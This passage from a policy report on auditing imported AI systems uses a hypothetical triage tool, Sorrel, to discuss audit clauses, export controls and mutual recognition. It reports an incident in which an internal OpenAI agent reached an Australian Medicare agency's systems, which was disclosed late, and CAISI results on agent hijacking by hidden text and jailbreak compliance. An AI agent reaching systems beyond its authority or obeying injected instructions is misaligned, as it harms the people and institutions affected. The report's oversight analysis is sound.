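| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded it but not told Australia | A deadline that starts when the company finds out |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff then had to check it | A named contact, and a rule for passing warnings on |

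A 72-hour reporting deadline would have cut about 26 of the 92 days. It would not have shortened the longest delay, which came before OpenAI discovered the breach, because the clock would have started only at discovery. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing what it called "billions" of past agent runs. A strict deadline without a duty to look for incidents might discourage that kind of review.

OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare about a vulnerability at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, but nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute did not hear about it until four days later. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* calls the timeliness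 and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also finds that the government's incident procedures were well designed for malicious hackers but not designed for an incident like this one. It recommends that Australia consider compulsory reporting with a time limit.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. But Australia learned this from OpenAI, three months late. A purchase contract would probably not have helped, because the agent was internal to OpenAI, not a product the government had bought. Only a statute or an agreement with the United States could cover a foreign developer whose experiments reach a country that isn't its customer.

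### A clause for Sorrel

To work, an audit right has to specify at least ten things: trigger, scope, access, deadline, place, confidentiality, publication, notice, cost and remedy. The Arvenian ministry could put the following clause in its contract with Tessel, though local lawyers would have to adapt it.

> 1. **Trigger.** The Institute may audit Sorrel before hospitals first use it, once a year after that, and after any serious incident or any update that could change urgency levels.
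> 2. **Scope.** The Institute chooses the questions and methods. It may examine anything that could affect patients' safety, equal treatment or privacy, including the language model and its filters.
> 3. **Access.** Tessel shall provide a working copy of the version in use, 50,000 free queries per audit, its test records, the system prompt and the logs. It shall provide source code if the Institute states in writing a question that the other material cannot answer. It shall obtain from Orrin a frozen version of the model for testing and, after a serious incident, Orrin's records of the case. This contract takes effect only when Tessel has shown the Ministry Orrin's signed consent.
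> 4. **Deadline.** Tessel shall deliver what the Institute requests within 10 working days, or within 2 after a serious incident. The Institute shall finish within 60 working days of receiving everything.
> 5. **Place.** The Institute tests Sorrel on its own premises. It reads source code in Arvenia, on an offline machine that Tessel supplies.
> 6. **Confidentiality.** Only people whom the Institute has named to Tessel may see trade secrets. They must not have worked for a competitor in the past two years, or join one within a year afterwards.
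> 7. **Publication.** The Institute publishes its findings. Tessel has 10 working days to correct errors and mark trade secrets. The Institute decides what to remove, and states what kind of information it removed.
> 8. **Notice.** Tessel shall telephone the Institute's duty officer within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident involving Sorrel or its language model, in any country, in use or in testing. It shall give 30 days' notice of updates, or same-day notice of urgent security repairs.
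> 9. **Cost.** Each party pays its own staff. Tessel pays for the queries, and for a repeat audit if its documents were seriously wrong.
> 10. **Remedy.** For each working day that Tessel is late, the Ministry may withhold 5% of that month's fee. After 20 working days it may end the contract and recover the extra cost of a replacement. The Institute may enforce this clause itself.

Because the audit is yearly, the institute can begin it without accusing Tessel of anything. Updates also trigger an audit, unless they couldn't affect urgency levels. Tessel could misjudge which updates matter, but it has to notify the institute of every update, and the institute can check Tessel's judgment.

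The main difference from the arrangement at OpenAI is that the institute chooses the questions. Tessel may worry that officials will look through everything it owns, so the clause limits them to matters that affect patients. This excludes Tessel's prices and its plans for the next product.

Distinguishing a 20% error rate from a 22% one takes about 13,000 cases across the two language groups. Running each case twice uses 26,000 of the 50,000 queries, leaving 24,000 for reworded notes and other experiments. The source-code rule follows the order in Article 74 of the EU AI Act.

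Tessel can't force Orrin to do anything, so its promise about Orrin's model is worth little without Orrin's consent. Requiring that consent before the purchase means that if Orrin refuses, the ministry can still buy something else. This requirement may delay the purchase by months, and some ministries will be tempted to drop it. Those that do should at least know which of their questions nobody will be obliged to answer.

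The institute's 60 days start when it has everything it asked for, so Tessel gains nothing by delivering slowly. Tessel also gets a date after which its engineers can return to their normal work.

The restrictions on staff follow a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues for cooling-off periods when people move between industry and audit work in either direction. They will make it harder to find auditors in a small country, where the few people who understand clinical language models may all have worked for the same firm. Arvenia might have to borrow an expert from abroad.

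Tessel would probably object most strongly to publication, and it could fairly argue that an official with no experience of its market might reveal a secret without recognising it. The ministry could let Tessel ask a judge to stop a particular disclosure, as long as warnings to hospitals go out in the meantime. The institute should also explain how far it relied on Tessel's statements. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for this purpose, and they regard the lowest, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, as the best that current AI audits achieve.

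The words "in testing" cover what the Californian definition leaves out, and the telephone call is included because of the Australian inbox. Twenty-four hours is too short for a full explanation, but Tessel only has to report that something has happened.

The remedy starts with deductions from the fee because the ministry won't want to switch off Sorrel over a late file. If the ministry could only end the contract, Tessel could guess that it would never do so. At 5% per working day, the deductions use up the month's fee after 20 working days, which is when the ministry gains the right to end the contract. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the buyer's interest, so the ministry should record why delay endangers patients. The clause's last sentence matters because the institute doesn't sign the contract, and in many legal systems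 only the parties can enforce a contract unless it provides otherwise.

### Models that anyone can test

The institute can test an open-weight model without an audit clause or anyone's consent, as long as no law forbids it. The US government's CAISI, for example, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way.

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. It ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so DeepSeek could neither see the questions nor change the model during the test. All seven models are now well out of date, but the design is still useful:

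| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average |
| Hijacking, where hidden text gives an agent malicious instructions | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey |
| Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94%, the American models with 8% |

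CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found much heavier censorship in Chinese than in English. A country that tested the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship, which is a good reason to test Sorrel in both of Arvenia's languages.

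The DeepSeek evaluation is open to reasonable criticism. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, and the Commerce Secretary used the release to warn against relying on foreign AI. Choosing which political narratives to test also required judgment, and CAISI did not run a matching test for American ones. "Twelve times as likely" could describe 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital. The comparison may also favor closed models, because their developers can put filters around them, while the downloaded weights ran without any filters DeepSeek may use in its own service. However, many firms run open-weight models without extra filters, so the test reflects a real use.

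The best answer to a charge of bias is that others can repeat the test. A Chinese university or Arvenia's institute could download the same weights, rerun at least the public benchmarks, and publish any results that differ. Nobody outside OpenAI and METR can check the Hugging Face transcripts in this way.

An institute that downloads a model's weights for free must still pay for the hardware to run them. DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, slightly more than eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors can hold. CAISI also could not use its method to oblige DeepSeek to explain its training data. Even if Tessel built Sorrel on an open-weight model, the institute would still need the clause to see Tessel's code, system prompt and logs.

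### Whether every importing country needs its own right

The argument for a separate right in every importing country goes like this:

1. Whether a system is safe depends partly on the people it is used on, their language and their hospitals.
2. Someone therefore has to test it in each country, and some of the tests need the provider's help.
3. Providers sometimes refuse that help or delay it.
4. Auditors in other countries have no duty to test for Arvenia's problems or to share what they find.
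5. So Arvenia needs its own enforceable right to audit.

The claim about local conditions is convincing for triage but much weaker for some other risks. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, it can do so in any country, and thirty institutes testing for that risk would mostly get the same result. The evidence for the claim about refusal is mixed. OpenAI invited its investigators back twice, yet it took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. The point about foreign auditors is probably the hardest to dispute, since even close allies can lose access to each other's testing. Whether Arvenia could rely on an approval from Belmark instead depends on what the exporting country can certify.

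Providers object to answering the same questions repeatedly. Suppose Tessel sells in 50 countries and each country's annual audit takes 20 days of staff time. The total is 1,000 days a year, or between four and five full-time engineers. Orrin would hardly notice, but a firm of 30 people would lose about a seventh of its staff to audits, including some who would otherwise be fixing Sorrel.

Skilled auditors are also scarce. Information Age reported that when Australia announced its plans, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" If staffing is a concern for a country the size of Australia, Arvenia can't expect to hire a full team. A right that nobody can use could do harm, because the public may assume that someone is checking.

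The most serious danger for a small country is that the provider will leave. Suppose Arvenia pays Tessel $300,000 a year, of which $60,000 is profit, and each yearly audit costs Tessel $80,000. Tessel then loses $20,000 a year by staying. It could raise its price, but if the ministry can't pay more, Tessel will leave, as Diebold left North Carolina. Even Australia seems aware that its bargaining power is limited, since PM&C recommends attracting AI firms' research to the country to gain leverage over them.

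Pooled regional audits would solve much of this problem. Five neighbouring countries could appoint one team to examine what is the same everywhere, such as Tessel's code, its security and the general behaviour of Orrin's model. Each country would then test Sorrel only on its own patients and in its own languages. If the shared audit costs Tessel $80,000 and each local test costs $10,000, Tessel pays $26,000 per country and keeps $34,000 of its profit in Arvenia. It would also have to give up five markets, rather than one, if it left.

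Medical device regulators already share audits. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can use one audit of a manufacturer's quality management system instead of each sending its own inspectors. This saves the manufacturer time, and each regulator still makes its own decisions about the product.

Pooling would be harder to arrange for AI, because the members would have to agree on who hires the auditors, where the team reads the code and who pays if the code leaks. One government might also want to protect a provider based in its territory. Five countries may take months to agree on an audit, which is acceptable for a yearly check but too slow after a death.

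Countries that pool their audits still need legal rights of their own. If only three of the five countries can compel Tessel to cooperate, Tessel can ignore the other two and offer them a discount to stay out of the pool. Each member therefore needs a clause or statute that lets the regional team act on its behalf, preferably with the same wording in every country. Each country should also keep the right to investigate serious incidents alone. Arvenia could then share the yearly audit with its neighbours and still demand Sorrel's logs the day after a patient dies.

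## What the exporting country can certify, require or forbid

Arvenia would save a good deal of money if it could accept checks already done in Belmark. That decision should depend on what the checks covered and whose rules they followed. Belmark's government also decides which duties Tessel has when it sells abroad, and what Tessel may show a foreign inspector.

### Whose rules the tester applied

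Mutual recognition is an arrangement in which countries accept each other's test results or certificates, so that a firm doesn't have to repeat the same test for every market. Usually, a body in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules. Arvenia would write the criteria, including tests in both its languages, and an accredited body in Belmark would apply them. Under some agreements, the importing country accepts the exporter's rules as well. Belmark's approval would then be enough, even if its rules didn't require testing in Arvenia's minority language.

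Article 39 of the EU AI Act takes the cautious approach. It lets a body outside the EU do the work of a notified body, but that body must apply the AI Act, not its own country's law. The EU must also have an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the Act's standards or ensure equivalent compliance. Article 39 would make little difference to Sorrel, because the Act lets providers assess their own triage systems unless the system is also a medical device that needs an outside check.

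These agreements can take years to come into operation. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that covered drug factory inspections, among other things, but the inspection part did not operate until 2017. Under WTO rules on technical barriers to trade, countries should accept foreign test results when they can, but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. A country with good reason to doubt the procedure can therefore still do its own testing.

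### American goods and American services

The ten US Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, which also restrict demands for source code, contain standards articles that mostly take the second, more generous approach. Malaysia, for example, has to admit American goods that meet US or international standards or procedures "without additional conformity assessment requirements". It must also make it easier to accept American procedures for goods that need no outside check in the United States, which can mean accepting the manufacturer's own word. The articles reproduced by CCIA differ more than its summary suggests:

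| Partner | What it has to accept from the United States |
|---|---|
| Argentina, Cambodia, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia | Goods that meet US or international standards or procedures, with no further assessment |
| Bangladesh | The same, if a government laboratory or an internationally accredited one issued the certificate |
| Ecuador | Much the same, but American standards count only if they are aligned with international ones |
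| Taiwan | A similar duty, with an emphasis on reports from internationally accredited bodies |
| El Salvador | No general duty to admit goods, but it must help American procedures gain acceptance |
| Guatemala | Nothing specific; its rules must not discriminate or disguise a trade restriction |

The duty to admit covers "goods" that "enter" the partner's territory, and several agreements limit it to "originating" goods. It clearly covers a bedside monitor with a model stored inside it. It probably does not cover a model that answers questions from a server in California, because only text enters the country. Downloaded software is less clear, since governments have argued for decades about whether it is a good or a service.

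CCIA expects the articles to help with AI-enabled hardware, cloud infrastructure and connected devices. That seems right for the hardware. But suppose an American monitor sends its readings to an online model, which decides when to sound the alarm. The maker would say that the certificate covers everything the monitor does. The importing country could reply that it has admitted the monitor and is now auditing a service. The importing country's argument fits the wording better, though a small country might not want to test it against a partner that can respond with tariffs.

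All ten agreements forbid discrimination against American digital services, and eight have an article on services generally. Most of these compare the treatment of American firms with that of domestic or other foreign firms, so requiring every triage service to pass the same audit should not breach them. Ecuador, however, promised to refrain from new barriers that "restrict U.S. services suppliers", without any such comparison, so even an audit that treats all suppliers equally could count as a new barrier.

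Even for goods, a partner keeps some freedom to do its own testing. If no American standard or procedure covers how well a monitor's alarm works on Malaysian patients, Malaysia can argue that it has nothing "applicable" to recognise. An exporter would answer that the article forbids additional assessment to stop countries from inventing new tests. Malaysia would be safer admitting the monitor and testing it before a public hospital buys it, because a buyer's choice isn't a condition of entry.

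### What the institutes learned by testing together

An exporter's test results are useful to Arvenia only if results from different laboratories and languages are comparable. The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint exercises partly to check whether they are. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the scores.

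For the next exercise, in early 2025, Singapore's institute led a group that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The group translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and human reviewers and an AI model judged the replies. The models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, but so did the AI judge's reliability. The participants also found that literal translation wasn't enough, because prompts have to make sense in the local culture, and that human reviewers needed clearer instructions.

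The unreliable judge is a bigger problem than it sounds. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to 10% of prompts in both English and Arvenia's minority language. In English, the judge catches 95% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. In the minority language, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%. The reported rates of unsafe answers are then

English: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.3%

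minority language: 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 16.0%

The report would show a gap that does not exist, and with other numbers the same kind of error could hide a real one. If Belmark's auditors send Arvenia results from an automated judge, the institute should have people who speak the language check a few hundred of the judge's decisions.

A third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents. The institutes mostly studied how to run such tests rather than how the agents scored, which was sensible because the methods were so new. These exercises therefore do not yet amount to a certificate that an importing country could accept.

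### Duties that stop at the border

The EU's AI Act applies to firms that place systems on the EU market, to deployers in the EU, and to firms abroad whose systems produce outputs that people use in the EU. It does not cover a system merely because the system comes from the EU. If Belmark were an EU country and Tessel sold a special version of Sorrel only to Arvenia, the Act would not require a technical file, logs or human oversight for that version. Human rights groups asked lawmakers to ban the export of systems that are illegal to use inside the EU, but the final Act contains no such ban.

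There is a reasonable argument for this, since Arvenia is entitled to make its own rules and European firms would lose sales if they had to follow two sets of rules while their competitors followed one. Still, Arvenia should ask whether it is buying the version sold in the EU, because a file already exists for that version. If the Arvenian version has a different language module, the EU file may leave out the part most likely to fail.

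An exporting government can certify, at little cost, that a product may legally be sold at home. For example, an EU country issues a certificate of free sale at a medical device manufacturer's request, confirming that the manufacturer may sell the device in the EU. The certificate protects a buyer from a device that the seller couldn't legally sell at home, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested the device on patients like the buyer's.

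The American government promotes AI exports. In July 2025 Trump signed the *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which created the American AI Exports Program. VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*, an editorial from the government's broadcaster, describes the aim as exporting "full-stack" packages to allies and partners. These packages contain everything from chips to applications. Groups of companies propose them, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

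A proposal has to cover the hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. It must also name the target countries, explain who will build and run the data centres, list the federal support the group wants, and comply with American export controls. The order's list does not include an independent audit, tests in the buyer's language or documents for the buyer's regulator. The security measures come closest, but a secure system can still make errors, such as misreading a nurse's note.

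A package could still make auditing easier. Arvenia's ministry has a contract with Tessel but not with Orrin, whereas a consortium could sign for both the application and the model. A government choosing between packages should ask for audit rights over every layer before it signs, while the companies still want the sale. However, the model, the cloud service and the chips that would attest to them all come from one country, whose government could interrupt all three.

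### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

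*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. They must therefore hire the auditor a month before the deadline for the standards that apply to the audited controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

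Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the point is correct. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow task and truthfully announce a favourable result. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

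The best defence of the Accord is that six competitors have publicly promised outside scrutiny, with dates that journalists can check, when Congress might have taken years to require as much. The Accord also mentions that laws may follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive signed it but called it only "a start".

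A foreign government gets no right to see the auditors' reports. The reports go to the board committee, according to the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). That wording doesn't stop a company from sharing them, so a buyer can ask for a copy in its contract. The EU's AI Office could demand a report if it needed one to check a developer's compliance with the AI Act. Arvenia might then see parts of it under a confidentiality arrangement with the EU.

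Companies would have good reason to refuse a full copy, because attackers could use a report on failing controls. Arvenia could accept a summary, provided it names the auditor and states the scope, the criteria and any serious unresolved problem. The summary would be of limited use, however, because the Accord's auditors examine whether a company's controls on matters such as cyberattacks and chemical threats work as intended. Orrin could pass that audit even if its model misread one in ten cases of chest pain.

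### When showing code counts as an export

A provider that is willing to show its code to a foreign inspector may still need its government's permission. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled source code or technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Letting the foreigner look at the material counts as a release if it reveals the technology, even if they take nothing away.

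| What an Arvenian inspector does | Is it normally an export under American rules? |
|---|---|
| Reads unpublished source code in the provider's California office | Yes, to the inspector's country |
| Receives a copy of the code or the secret weights in Arvenia | Yes |
| Sends questions to a model that stays on American servers | Not of the model itself, because it doesn't move |
| Downloads weights that the developer has published | Generally no, because published software is mostly outside the rules |

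Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the use. Ordinary business software can usually go to a friendly country without one. If Belmark had American-style rules, Tessel's scoring code would probably not need a licence. Orrin's weights might, and the rules for weights can change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

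Other exporting countries have different rules. The EU's controls mostly concern software and technology that leave the EU, including files that someone abroad can open, so reading code in a Dublin office raises fewer problems than reading it on a screen in Arvenia. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. An American reviewer who wanted to examine TikTok's algorithm might then have needed approval from the Chinese government, which the review was meant to guard against.

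Exporting governments have serious reasons not to give inspectors a general exemption from export controls. A model that sorts patients may also help someone attack a network, and a spy could easily work at a safety institute. But a provider that does not want to be inspected can also use the controls as an excuse, by saying that a licence would take too long and never applying for one.

Arvenia can prevent much of this before it signs. It should make Tessel and Orrin state how their governments classify each part of Sorrel, and obtain any licence before the contract takes effect. The inspectors' nationalities matter because American rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an expert borrowed from a neighbouring country might need a separate licence. Under the audit clause for Sorrel, inspectors read the code in Arvenia, which protects them from interference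 but makes the reading an export. A test in an enclave in Corland sends only the results abroad, not the weights.

Leaving the model on the exporter's servers does not protect against a broader order. When the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, an Arvenian auditor halfway through a set of ordinary queries would have had to stop. The institute should therefore run the most important tests first and save every reply as it arrives. A contract could require the provider to pay for the delay, but it could not make the provider restore access against its own government's order.

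The restrictions also made open-weight models more attractive. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) relays a report that businesses are becoming more interested in them, partly because neither the developer nor a government can easily withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In July, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, backed open-source models with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). That phrase gives governments a reason to test such models but doesn't help them cover the cost.

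### Whether to rely on the exporter's audit

An exporting country often has better auditors and access than an importing country. Under an American order of June 2026, described by Newsday, developers can voluntarily let the federal government examine the national security risks of their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Arvenia's institute could not match that, and it would gain little by repeating the work for risks that are the same in every country.

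The exporter's government wants the product to sell, and it may also want to keep what it learns to itself. The American framework for these reviews was confidential, and a coalition asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A foreign ministry that cannot read the criteria can't tell what a pass means. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the American testing centre, now called CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the Accord. None of this shows that anyone has altered a result, but a government that found a useful weakness in an exported model would have a motive to delay telling the buyers, and Arvenia would have no way of knowing.

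Local conditions are a more ordinary reason for caution. Suppose Belmark's auditors find that Sorrel gets the level wrong for 1% of patients under 65 and 3.5% of those 65 or older. In Belmark, 40% of emergency patients are in the older group, so the overall error rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2%, which matches the 98% in Tessel's file. In Arvenia, only 20% are in that group. If the rates for each age group carried over, Arvenia could expect an error rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.5%.

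The institute can make this adjustment without testing anybody if the foreign report gives results for each group, not just the total. It can't adjust for malaria or for notes in the minority language, because Belmark had no such cases to report. If the institute's own test then finds errors in 20% of Arvenian cases, the patients' ages don't explain that rate.

So Arvenia should rely on the exporter's work on code security, dangerous capabilities and the provider's internal controls, check a small part of that work, and spend its own money on testing the system with its own patients and languages. To check Belmark's test, the institute could pick 200 cases at random and ask to rerun them. If the true error rate is 2%, it should find about four mistakes, and the chance of finding 12 or more is roughly one in a thousand. If Belmark's hospitals cannot send their patients' notes abroad, an Arvenian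 official can travel to Belmark, draw the sample there and watch the test run.
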